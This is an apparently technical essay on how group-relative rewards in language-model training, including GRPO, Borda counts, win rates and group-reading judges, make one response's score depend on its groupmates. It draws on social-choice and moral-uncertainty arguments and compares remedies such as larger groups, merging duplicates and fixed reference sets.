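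A judge with cyclic preferences, however, can reverse the order of two responses even when it is the only judge. Suppose it narrowly prefers x to y but clearly prefers y to z and z to x. If the group contains only x and y, x gets the higher reward. If z is added, each response has one win. Wang, Zhu and colleagues break such cycles by asking the judge several times and discarding the verdicts with the least support. Here they would discard the narrow preference for x over y, which leaves y first, z second and x last. The resulting ranking is consistent within the group, but adding z has moved y above x.

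Comparing every pair also requires many calls to the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer calls because it compares each response with one "pivot" response from the same group. Sharing a pivot removes differences due to uneven opponents, but it makes all the other responses' scores depend on which response is the pivot.

### Judges that read the whole group

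A judge can also read all the responses at once. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to read up to four translations of a text, write a comparison, rank them and score each one, because judges that score each translation alone often give several of them full marks. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations when it read them separately, and to between 22% and 40% when it read them together.

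Reading the translations together also improved the rankings. Gemini ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70.1% when it read them as a group. On a difficult set with idioms and slang, where it had to pick a human translation over a model's, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 88.9%. GRRM averaged 64.4%, against 48.6% for a similar model that wrote a judgment of each translation alone. A conventional reward model trained on comparisons averaged 62.1%, but it did far worse than GRRM on the difficult set.

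The difference was larger in training. For translations from English into seven other languages, a separate judge's score for the policy rose from 65.7 to 83.9 with GRRM as the reward. It fell to 8.2 with the similar model that judged each translation alone, partly because the policy had learned to answer in English. But training with BLEURT, an older metric that also scores each translation separately, by comparing it with a human reference, led to a score of 82.0.

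None of the guarantees about order apply to a judge like GRRM, because a new response can change the scores of the existing ones. Yang, Cheng and colleagues say that its scores have no meaning outside the group and warn that the best of four poor translations may still score highly. Reading the whole group could improve a judge's ranking accuracy, which is its average agreement with reference rankings, but the judge could still reverse its order of A and B when the group changes.

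### When a response changes its groupmates' rewards

Subtracting the group mean is harmless with ordinary rewards because a response doesn't affect the other responses' rewards. When rewards come from win rates or a judge like GRRM, each response can change the rewards of the others. In November 2026, Gao and colleagues published a theorem on what GRPO trains a model toward in this case.

For a response y, let own(y) be the reward that y can expect for itself, averaged over draws of its groupmates. Let ext(y) be the total reward that its G − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in their group. If the objective is the group's average reward, y contributes to it through both. The true gradient therefore raises the probability of y in proportion to

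$$\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$$

relative to the policy's average. GRPO instead compares y's reward with the average reward of its groupmates. If y raises their rewards, it raises the standard for itself. The expected mean-centred update is the one for

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

The true gradient gives a response's effect on its groupmates, ext(y), a weight of +1, while GRPO gives it −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size (K in the paper). With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out. When it varies between responses, GRPO penalises a response for helping its groupmates and rewards it for harming them, which Gao and colleagues compare to a zero-sum tournament.

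The problem is clearest with a reward for diversity. Suppose developers want the policy to offer varied advice, so they give both responses in a pair a bonus when they differ. Subtracting the mean cancels the bonus because both responses get the same amount, and GRPO trains as if there were no bonus. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. The share stays below one half however large the group is.

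Win rates behave differently because they always sum to G/2. Whatever y wins, its groupmates lose, so ext(y) is G/2 − own(y). The true gradient is then zero, because the group's average win rate is always one half and no training can raise it. GRPO's weight on y's own win rate becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}$$

GRPO thus amplifies a term that cannot change the group's average reward. Gao and colleagues call this harmless when the win rate is the only reward. The extra factor changes only the length of each step, and people train on win rates to improve individual responses, not to raise the average win rate. The factor matters when developers add a win rate to another reward, such as one for correctness. It doubles the win rate's intended weight in groups of two and increases it by 14% in groups of eight.

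### Testing the theorem

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO to follow the true gradient. It credits each response with G times the change that response causes in the group's average reward. They find that change by removing the response and recomputing the rewards of the others, which needs no further calls to a judge when the rewards are built from pairwise comparisons.

The first experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A response also received a bonus for differing from the others in its group. The theorem gives exact predictions of the final probabilities for 12 runs, and in each of these the absolute differences between trained and predicted probabilities summed to at most 0.018. In groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, while Team-GRPO gave the four options 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%.

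The next test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers people in different countries gave. The model had to answer as a random adult from a given country, so its answers should vary as the population's do. A response's reward was higher if its answer was common in that country and lower if another response in the group gave the same answer. The table gives the squared error on questions not used in training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

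| Group size | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model worse than it was before training, because the trained model nearly always gave the majority's answer. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help (the error was 0.508). A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gave an error of 0.131, so most of the damage came from subtracting the group's own mean.

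Suppose that in the uncle's case 60% of people would tell him the truth and 40% would withhold it, and the developers want the policy to reflect that division. By the same formula, GRPO with this reward would end with the policy telling him 100% of the time with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight. As the groups grow very large, the figure would approach 70%, which is still above the intended 60%.

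In a third test, the model answered open-ended requests, and the reward multiplied an answer's quality by its difference from the other answers in its group. Training in groups of two with GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. But Team-GRPO's first answer scored lower on quality, at 8.51 against 9.04 for GRPO.

### What carries over to ranks

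The theorem covers any reward that treats the groupmates symmetrically, which includes ranks and win rates. But all three experiments used only rewards for diversity or for matching a distribution, so the rise in error from 0.20 to 0.49 isn't evidence that training on ranks pushes a policy toward the majority's view.

Team-GRPO doesn't fix rank training either. The win rates in a group average one half, and they still do after removing any response, so Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation is less of a concern for ranks than for diversity rewards. Without ties or cycles, the spread of win rates is the same in every group of a given size, so the division only rescales the step.

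The theorem has more uncertain consequences for judges like GRRM, whose scores needn't sum to a constant. Suppose a frank response leads the judge to notice that others in its group are evasive and to lower their scores. GRPO credits the frank response for that drop as well as for its own score. It would also credit a response whose misleading argument made sound advice look worse. The size of the effect depends on how much one response changes the judge's scores for the others, which developers can measure by removing that response and scoring the rest again.

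## Deciding whether the dependence is a fault

A developer who finds that response E has reversed the order of A and B must decide whether to change the scoring procedure. Philosophers and economists have argued about such reversals for decades, and some accept or welcome them. But they wrote about voters or moral theories facing a fixed list of options, so their arguments don't always apply to responses sampled from a policy.

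### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Defenders of the Borda count usually excuse its dependence on irrelevant alternatives by citing Arrow's theorem. The theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings into one combined ranking. With three or more options, no such method can follow unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter control of every result and also satisfy Arrow's independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem with the idea of merging many preferences into one, not a defect of some particular voting rule.

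Arrow's condition is about changes in rankings, but a similar result covers changes in the set of options. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill told Luke Muehlhauser that any voting rule with certain more essential properties must violate Contraction Consistency, the condition that removing options that were not among the best does not change which options are best.

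In the running case, menu independence requires A and B to keep the order they have in a group of two. In that group, the ranks show only that 0.6 of the credence favours A and 0.4 favours B, so A should come first. The same reasoning applies to every pair on which the two reward models disagree, so the honesty model's ranking determines the order of all those pairs, as it does in a knockout. With three equally weighted reward models whose rankings form a cycle, the pairwise results don't form a consistent order.

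Standardising the scores doesn't help, because in a group of two the theory with more credence still determines the ranking. Adding raw scores helps only if they share a unit. The theorem therefore justifies the dependence only when the scores don't share a unit. It also gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to other voting rules.

### The case for tolerating it

The simplest menu-independent rule is to follow the theory with the most credence, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject it in *Moral Uncertainty*, using the example of a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If the judge acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would make a riot much less likely.

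The judge has 0.35 credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks a guilty verdict first, then a retrial, then acquittal. The judge has 0.34 credence in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then a guilty verdict, and 0.31 in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then a guilty verdict. If the judge follows the theory with the highest credence, the judge convicts an innocent man because of a 0.01 lead over common-sense morality. The Borda count chooses the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

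This example supports the Borda count without supporting menu dependence, because removing any one option leaves the other two in the same order. The result is less secure if a language model generates the options. Suppose it also produces slightly worse versions of the guilty verdict, which every theory ranks immediately below the original:

| Worse copies of the guilty verdict | Guilty | Retrial | Acquittal |
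|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.26 |

With two copies, the guilty verdict wins, although theories with 0.65 of the credence rank it below both alternatives.

Other voting rules also choose the retrial in the original case. Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which elect the option that beats every other option head to head whenever one exists. MacAskill and his co-authors reject these methods because they violate Updating Consistency, which requires that if a theory ranks x above y and x is already ahead, raising the credence in that theory must not put y ahead.

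They illustrate the failure with a military commander who is choosing between four plans and has credence in five theories. A Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest first selects a plan to give the commander's soldiers much heavier weapons. When credence in the fifth theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches to bombing an ammunition factory, even though that theory ranks it below the first plan. Every Condorcet method can fail in this way, but the Borda count can't, because a theory's contribution to the gap between two options' scores grows in proportion to its credence.

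That guarantee applies only to a fixed group. Suppose the group contains only A and B, and A leads with w = 0.6. The developers then become more confident in the honesty theory, which favours A, so they raise w to 0.7. They also draw a new group that contains A, B and two responses like E. A's lead is now 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B wins despite the higher w. The main argument for choosing the Borda count over its rivals therefore fails when the group changes between scorings.

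MacAskill and his co-authors acknowledge that the Borda count violates Contraction Consistency and are unsure how serious this is. One reason for concern they consider is that an agent whose preferences change with the menu might accept a series of trades that leaves it strictly worse off. They doubt such arguments, citing work by Arif Ahmed, but Gustafsson replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that a very simple form of planning ahead defeats Ahmed's defence.

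The other reason is tactical voting, since voters can manipulate a Borda election by misreporting their rankings. This kind of misreporting doesn't arise with moral theories or frozen reward models. But someone who controls which responses enter the group can still add weak ones to help a favourite, so protection from manipulation depends on who chooses the responses.

MacAskill has also argued that reversals are reasonable when theories make competing claims. Suppose three theories with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 rank three job applicants in a cycle. The Borda count picks the third applicant, although theories with a combined credence of 0.6 rank the second above the third. A defender of the third can answer that theories with an even higher combined credence rank the first above the second. If the first withdraws, this defence no longer applies, so it makes sense for the second to win.

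This explanation works for cycles, but the reversal that E causes doesn't involve one. Both reward models rank E below B, so E's presence doesn't answer the complaint that 0.6 of the credence favours A over B. MacAskill himself finds some violations clearly irrational. In the interview, he describes someone who prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry but switches on learning that the shop also sells chocolate, although their view of the first two hasn't changed. Such a person would have reason to spend resources learning about an option they know they won't take. A developer using the Borda count could likewise have reason to spend resources on extra samples even if none could win.

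### Ranks as evidence of intensity

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the dependence can be useful and that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a method from considering how strongly people prefer one option to another.

In one example, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 245 points per hundred voters and y gets 210. If the first group moves z to last place, x still has 245 but y now has 255 and wins. No voter has changed the order of x and y, but z no longer lies between them in the first group's ranking, which suggests that that group's preference for x over y is weaker.

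The inference assumes an observer who knows that a voter assigns a high, a middle and a low value to three options, x, y and z, and who considers every assignment equally likely. If z has the middle value, the gap between x and y is the full distance from high to low. If z has the highest or lowest value, the gap is only part of that distance. On average, then, the gap is larger when z lies between the other two. Maskin adds that this is the only such inference the observer can make without knowing more about how the values are distributed.

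Maskin proposes a modified condition that makes an exception only for this evidence. If each voter orders x and y the same way in two sets of rankings, and places the same number of options between them in both, then the combined order of x and y must also be the same in both. A method may therefore use the number of options between x and y, but it must ignore where the other options fall outside that interval.

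Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. On this reading, adding E to a group of A and B leaves E last for the honesty model but moves it between B and A for the welfare model. The condition therefore permits the reversal here, but would forbid it in the doomsday trolley, where both theories rank the extra option last.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous method that satisfies this condition and five others that most standard voting rules meet. These include treating all voters alike, treating all options alike and responding when an option rises in someone's ranking. The result depends on these other conditions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition and other reasonable criteria but are far from the Borda count. A developer can therefore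 accept that the between-count can matter without having to add one point for each response in between.

In one respect, Maskin's assumption suits sampled responses better than political candidates. If the policy generates all the responses independently, nothing distinguishes them before someone reads them. Suppose also that a theory's scores are spread evenly over what the policy generates. In a group of G responses, the expected gap between two responses with k others between them is then

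$$\frac{1+k}{G+1}$$

of the theory's full range. This is proportional to the gap that the Borda count assigns, so under these conditions the count is a fair estimate of intensity.

Near-copies break the assumption. If E is known to be a reworded B, its welfare score can be expected to be close to B's whatever A's score is, so finding E between B and A reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap between A and B. Unevenly distributed scores cause a different error. They make the between-count reflect how often the policy generates responses in a range of scores, not how wide the range is. Win rates have the same problem.

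Maskin's argument also assumes that the ranking reflects underlying strengths of preference. MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda count for theories that they interpret as having no such strengths. If Kant's theory doesn't define how much worse murder is than lying, counting the options ranked between them can't reveal it. If the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful, developers can read them directly. A and B differ by 1.4 points on welfare whether or not the policy generates E. Inferring gaps from the number of options in between is most useful when real gaps exist but only the scorer's ordering is reliable. *GOPO* describes reward models in roughly this way.

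Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, takes a middle position. A third option can provide information that reasonably changes how two others compare, but it may provide little or none. Nehring's main examples of uninformative options are minor variants of an existing option and inferior options, meaning those that everyone ranks below some other option. Adding enough suitably chosen inferior options can make any option that is not inferior the Borda winner. Nehring concludes that the Borda rule is prone to serious error, especially when there are many options. E is an example of both kinds, since it is a variant of B and both reward models rank it below B. In later slides, *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), Nehring describes dependence on context as inescapable given Arrow's theorem but still objects to treating rank as a measure of intensity.

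### How finely to divide the options

MacAskill and his co-authors consider a similar problem that arises when one option is split into minor variants. In their version of the trolley problem, Sophie can divert the trolley with a switch, stop it by pushing a large man in front of it, or do nothing. Given her credences in three moral theories, the Borda count ranks using the switch first. But if the switch can be moved left or right and each direction counts as a separate option, the Borda count ranks doing nothing first, even though the two directions are equally good according to all three theories.

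Their remedy is a measure, which gives each option a size. The sizes add up to one, and splitting an option divides its size among the parts. An option's Borda score under a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If each of Sophie's original options has a size of 1/3, each direction of the switch has 1/6, and flicking the switch wins again. The measure also fixes variance voting, in which splitting an option would otherwise change the variance of every theory.

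However, the repair is complete only if the variants are equally good. Suppose A and "withhold the truth" each have size 1/2, and "withhold the truth" divides equally into B and E.

| Response | Before the division | After the division |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell him | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: withhold it | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| E: withhold it and invent a story | – | −0.35 |

The average score for withholding the truth is still −0.10, so the measure has kept the comparison between the two kinds of advice unchanged. But best-of-n returns a single text, and B now scores higher than A because it gains from being better than another version of the same advice.

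The choice of measure is also disputed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that no natural measure seems to prevent the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. He also objects that the Borda count treats the gaps between options as meaningful even for theories that only rank them. Gustafsson considers the suggestion that an option's size should be the probability a person would have given it before seeing any evidence. He finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on their past probabilities. He also cites Marcus Pivato's criticism that the measure has no justification beyond making the method work.

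Sampling automatically supplies a measure, in which the size of a piece of advice is the probability that the policy generates it. If the policy expresses the same advice in two wordings instead of one, the probabilities of the two wordings add up to the original probability, as the remedy requires. In a large group, counting responses gives nearly the same result as using these probabilities.

But Tarsney's objection is especially strong against this measure. The sampling temperature, the system prompt and the training data all affect how often the policy gives a piece of advice, but not whether the uncle should hear the truth.

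Frequency can still be evidence. Self-consistency works on maths problems because independent chains of reasoning reach the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. A policy's tendency to advise withholding the truth may likewise reflect good reasons for doing so. But the Borda count doesn't use frequency this way. Each extra response like C, which both reward models rank between A and B, adds 0.2 to A's lead over B, even though the popularity of asking the uncle what he wants to know isn't evidence for telling him. A developer who trusts the policy's frequencies could count each response as a vote for the advice it gives, or use the frequencies to adjust the credence weights.

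Gustafsson points out another gap in the remedy. A measure deals with dividing an option, but adding a duplicate to the menu can still change the variance and therefore the choice. He holds that duplicates should make no difference. A language model divides an option when it expresses the same advice in more ways without generating it more often. It adds duplicates when it generates the advice more often, which further training can easily cause.

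The measure is also relevant to choosing between two versions of the Borda count. The Narrow version compares an option only with the others available, while the Broad version compares it with every possible option. Only the Narrow version violates Contraction Consistency. MacAskill and his co-authors tentatively prefer it, partly because nobody can work out how an option ranks among all possible ones.

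A large sample makes something like the Broad version practical, with the policy's responses in place of all possible options. One more response then hardly changes the result. But this approach has the same problem that MacAskill raises in the interview about the Broad version. If one theory has 0.99 credence and ranks A above B, and another has 0.01 and ranks B above A, choosing A seems obviously right. Yet the Broad version can choose B if the two are close together in the first theory's ranking and far apart in the second's. When the distance is measured by the policy's responses, this happens if 0.5% of them fall between A and B under the first theory and 60% under the second, since 0.99 × 0.005 is less than 0.01 × 0.6. MacAskill says such results look like "faking" meaningful gaps where a theory has none.

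### Choices that every theory ranks worse

Gustafsson's main argument doesn't require a third option. Suppose developers have equal credence in the honesty and welfare theories and expect a new argument to raise one of them to 0.6. If honesty gains, the policy will have to choose between a blunt answer and a compromise. If welfare gains, it will have to choose between a comforting answer and the same compromise. In this adaptation of Gustafsson's case, the values are:

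| Response | Honesty theory | Welfare theory |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 5 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Comforting answer | 1 | 5 |

In a group of two, the Borda count and variance voting both follow the theory with more credence. They choose the blunt answer if honesty gains credence and the comforting one if welfare does. If the honesty theory is true, the new argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The calculation for the welfare theory is the same. Always choosing the compromise gives 4 under both theories. The developers therefore know in advance that their method leads to a plan with a lower expected value under either theory.

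Committing to the compromise in advance would avoid this, but Gustafsson objects that it means ignoring the new argument when it arrives. The available options in this case depend on which theory gains credence, which may seem contrived, but the same problem appears in his more complicated version, where chance determines the options separately.

The argument applies to any method that avoids comparing the sizes of gaps across theories. That includes My Favourite Theory, which is menu independent when the favoured theory is, so the argument is not one for menu independence. Adding values on one fixed scale avoids the problem, but Gustafsson concedes that the choice of scale may be arbitrary. The case also depends on credences that change, so developers who set the credence weights once and never revise them won't encounter it in this form.

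A third response can even correct the error. Suppose all three answers are in the group when honesty has a weight of 0.6. Each theory's values are now 5, 4 and 1 in some order, so both theories have the same standard deviation. Standardising therefore leaves the order of the weighted raw totals unchanged: 4.0 for the compromise, 3.4 for the blunt answer and 2.6 for the comforting one. Adding the comforting answer, which comes last, moves the compromise above the blunt answer, and the resulting plan is better under both theories. The third answer helps because the gap between the first two can now be compared with another gap within each theory. The Borda count ignores the sizes of the gaps and still chooses the blunt answer, by 1.2 to 1.0.

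Violating menu independence clearly improves the decision here because the third answer happens to give both theories the same spread, whereas E pushed the two spreads further apart.

### Sampling noise and policy dependence

None of these arguments justifies letting sampling noise change a ranking. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that a different set of options may justify a different choice. But when a developer runs the same prompt twice, the policy could have generated the same responses both times, so the two samples differ only by chance. On Maskin's view, the between-count is evidence about an average gap, so a small group gives a less reliable estimate. Nehring and Gustafsson object to changes caused by near-copies, whether or not those copies appear by chance.

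Noise can also make a scoring procedure fail a test like Gustafsson's. Suppose C is available every time, but the procedure returns A on half the draws and B on the other half. With the original raw scores, it averages 10 for honesty and 1.0 for welfare, while always returning C gives 11 and 1.1. C's averages stay higher on both reward models as long as the procedure returns A on between about 43% and 57% of draws and B on the rest. The calculation compares score differences only within each reward model, so it doesn't need a shared unit.

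Policy dependence is harder to judge, because it remains in the large-group limit and some of these arguments support it. Someone who accepts Maskin's inference can treat the policy's responses as a reasonable standard of comparison, provided they are varied, while someone who accepts Tarsney's objection will see them as an irrelevant fact about a particular model. The disagreement matters most in training, where the policy changes with every update and the order of two fixed pieces of advice can change with it.

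## Reducing the dependence: the choices and what each costs

A developer may want to remove only the sampling noise, which hardly anyone defends, and keep the policy dependence, which some people think is legitimate. The simplest way to do this is to generate more responses.

### Larger groups

In the earlier calculation, where A leads on average, B came out ahead in 24% of groups of eight and 0.7% of groups of 256. The larger groups require 32 times as many responses per prompt and do not remove policy dependence.

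In training, the budget of responses per update is usually fixed, so larger groups mean fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, calculate the best compromise for mean-centred training. With N responses in total and groups of size G, the expected squared error of an update is

$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N(G-1)}$$

The first term grows with G because the batch covers fewer prompts, and $c_1$ measures how much the ideal update differs between prompts. The last term shrinks because the other responses give a better estimate of the policy's average reward. The error is smallest at

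$$G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

so groups of eight are best when $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, and groups of 64 only when it is 3,969 times as large. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* had already derived a law of this kind. Gong and colleagues found that the best size varies between tasks and during training, so they re-estimate it from a pilot sample, mostly every 50 steps. On maths and coding tasks, this worked better than any fixed size they tried. A developer who enlarges groups to steady the rankings may therefore make the updates noisier overall.

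*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) varies the group size by prompt. For questions with a definite answer, it generates a few responses and stops once a calibrated test leaves only one plausible answer. Across maths, science and coding tasks, it needed 49–70% fewer responses than fixed groups to reach the same accuracy. The calibration requires prompts with known correct answers, so it can't be used in the uncle's case.

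### Merging near-duplicates

A developer can also keep only one version of each piece of advice before ranking. In the group of A, B and E, merging E into B leaves two responses, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. In the group of seven where three versions of E made B the winner, merging makes C the winner again. Merging removes the sampling noise and policy dependence that come from repetition.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a duplicate. In maths, two responses with the same final answer are duplicates for this purpose. Moral advice has no such test, and each obvious substitute fails somewhere:

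- **Similar wording.** "Tell him" and "don't tell him" are nearly the same text.
- **Similar scores.** B and E are 14 points apart on honesty, so this rule would keep both and leave the reversal in place. It might also merge C and D, which give different advice.
- **The same recommendation.** This rule merges B and E, but it treats an invented story as a detail of wording, which the honesty theory would dispute.

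A threshold can bring back the original problem. Suppose F is close enough to merge with both B and E, but B and E are too far apart to merge with each other. If the rule merges everything connected by a chain, B and E count as one response when the policy generates F and as two when it doesn't.

Merging also gives rare advice more influence. A kind of advice with a 1% probability appears in 47% of groups of 64, and after merging it counts as much as the most common kind. In very large groups every kind appears, so the result depends on which kinds of advice the policy can give but not on how often it gives them.

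In training, each copy still needs an advantage. If E simply receives B's, training reinforces the invented story whenever it reinforces B.

### Deleting dominated responses

A response is dominated if every reward model ranks it below the same other response. Both models rank E below B, so a developer could delete E before counting without deciding whether it is a duplicate.

With two reward models and no ties, this stops Borda reversals completely. Take any two responses x and y that survive. The models must disagree about them, since otherwise the developer would have deleted the one that both rank lower. This holds for every surviving pair, so the two rankings are exact opposites, and the same number k of survivors lies between x and y in both. If the model with weight w ranks x higher, x's lead is

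$$w(1+k) - (1-w)(1+k) = (2w-1)(1+k)$$

This is positive whenever w is above one half. Another response can change k, or remove x or y by dominating it, but can't reverse their order.

The drawback, by the same formula, is that the surviving responses always follow the ranking of the model with the larger weight. Its top response therefore always wins, and the developers could discard the welfare model and get the same winner. In the original group, C wins when all four responses are counted. But C dominates D, so D is deleted, and A then wins with 1.2 points to 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

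Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "No Compromise" when it occurs in Nash voting. In their trolley example, an agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit X people. When X is above 2, the best option under utilitarianism is pushing, followed by diverting and then doing nothing, and deontology reverses this order. No option is dominated, and the Borda count selects pushing or doing nothing, depending on which theory has more credence. Variance voting selects diverting when the credences are similar.

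With three reward models, even the guarantee against reversals fails. For a different prompt, suppose that models with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 rank responses A, B and C as follows:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 0.35 | B, C, A |
| 0.25 | C, A, B |

When only A and B are compared, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35. When C is added, B leads with 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.10 points to A's 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05. C comes last with 0.85, but neither A nor B dominates it, because the second model ranks C above A and the third ranks C above both.

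Adding reward models also reduces the number of responses that can be deleted. If the models' rankings are unrelated, an average of 2.7 out of eight responses remain with two models and 4.5 with three. Ecoffet and Lehman's objection that a third theory could bring back the doomsday option is an extreme case of this. They suggest calculating the variances without actions that the current policy never takes, but they don't test this. They suspect that any full solution would have other undesirable effects.

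Deletion helps even less with standardised rewards, where two models are enough for a reversal. Suppose the candidates are A, B, C and a comforting lie that scores −30 on honesty and 1.8 on welfare. Deletion doesn't remove the lie, because the welfare model ranks it first. With the lie included, the honesty scores are about 30 times as spread out as the welfare scores, well past the ratio of 15 at which B overtakes A.

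### A fixed reference set

A developer can compare each response with the same stored set of responses instead of with the others in its group. A response's score is then its weighted win rate against the stored set. This score doesn't depend on the rest of the group, so menu independence holds by construction. Team-GRPO's correction is also unnecessary, because no response can change the rewards of others in its group.

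The ranking now depends on which responses the developers store, and that choice is a value judgement. If they store the original A, B, C and D, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.30. If they store A, B and E, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.47. Each stored set ranks A and B the same way in every group, but the two sets rank them in opposite orders. Tarsney's objection that no measure over options is the natural one applies equally to a reference set of stored responses.

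A stored set also leaves out the direct comparison between A and B. If no stored response falls between A and B under either model, the two tie, even though 0.6 of the credence favours A.

Sampling noise can enter once, when the developers create the set. Suppose they draw 20 responses from the policy used in the earlier flip-rate calculation. A very large set would favour A, but about 23% of sets of 20 favour B. If the developers draw one of those sets, redrawing the group can't correct the error, because B will rank above A in every group.

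### Quantiles under a reference policy

The stored responses can come from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses such a policy, though not for the sake of menu independence. It defines a response's reward as its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. The rewards of the reference policy's own responses are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an exact value for a normalising constant that is otherwise very hard to estimate. Training can then use one response at a time instead of pairs.

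They estimated the quantile using 1 to 20 stored responses per prompt. With a Llama model, their method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on one dataset with one stored response per prompt, and 49.8% after training on another with three. The best rival method reached 49.2% and 47.0%. With a single stored response, the reward can only be 0 or 1, so these results don't show that the quantiles were accurate.

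Storing more responses helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy itself, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, whose responses mostly scored above nearly everything in the stored set. The same problem arises if the policy improves a lot during training. A response that would outscore 99% of the reference policy's output has an 82% chance of beating all 20 stored responses, in which case it ties with any better response.

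*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) also uses quantiles from a stored set. In its maths experiments, preparing the stored responses added at most 5% to training time. However, its version of GRPO transforms the quantiles and then standardises them within each group, so the sizes of the advantages depend on the group again. With several rewards, the order of the advantages could also depend on the group, unless the developers add the quantiles together before standardising.

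When a judge compares responses directly, using a reference set requires more comparisons. Comparing eight responses with eight stored anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight responses with each other takes 28. Wang, Zhu and colleagues generate the anchors from a fixed reference policy, because anchors from the current policy would improve during training and lower the reward of an unchanged response. In their tests, 8 to 16 anchors gave most of the benefit. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, which they tentatively attribute to redundant anchors.

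### RankBuffer and anchors that change

*RankBuffer* (2026), which appeared in September, reduces the number of comparisons by storing the anchors in order. For each prompt it keeps a list of responses from worst to best, starting with four from Nectar, a public collection of ranked answers. Scoring a group takes three steps:

1. A language-model judge reads the list and one new response, and decides where in the list the response belongs. It does this separately for each response.
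2. If several responses land in the same interval between anchors, the judge reads them together and ranks them.
3. The method joins these rankings into one order for the group and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst response to +1 for the best.

The method then updates the list. A response that falls below the lowest anchor or above the highest can become a new end point, and an interval that receives at least three responses gains a new anchor from among them. An inner anchor is removed if no response has landed next to it for three passes through the data. By the end of training, the average list had grown from 4 anchors to about 7.5.

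The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on groups of eight sampled responses and averaged its scores on four tests of chat and writing. The same Qwen judge provided the training rewards and graded the tests, so the scores partly measure how well each method fitted the model to that judge.

| Method | Average score | Judge requests (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, each response scored alone | 53.1 | 31 |
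| Wins against the rest of the group | 57.7 | 104 |
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 219 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37 |
| RankBuffer, list frozen after the first pass | 55.0 | 36 |

RankBuffer nearly matched comparisons within the group with about a third as many requests. It still used 3.5 times as many tokens for judging as ordinary GRPO, because the judge has to process the anchors each time.

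This poor result conflicts with Wang, Zhu and colleagues' own tests, in which fixed anchors did slightly better than comparisons within the group (39.4% against 38.7% on AlpacaEval2, with the larger reward model). The difference may be due to the source of the anchors, which came from a reference policy in their tests, while *RankBuffer* reran the method with Nectar answers. In RankBuffer's own lists, the Nectar answers fell towards the bottom during training as the policy's responses filled the top, so a policy judged only against Nectar answers would often have beaten all of them. When the first anchors came from the policy, however, the frozen list scored higher than the updated one (56.5 against 55.3).

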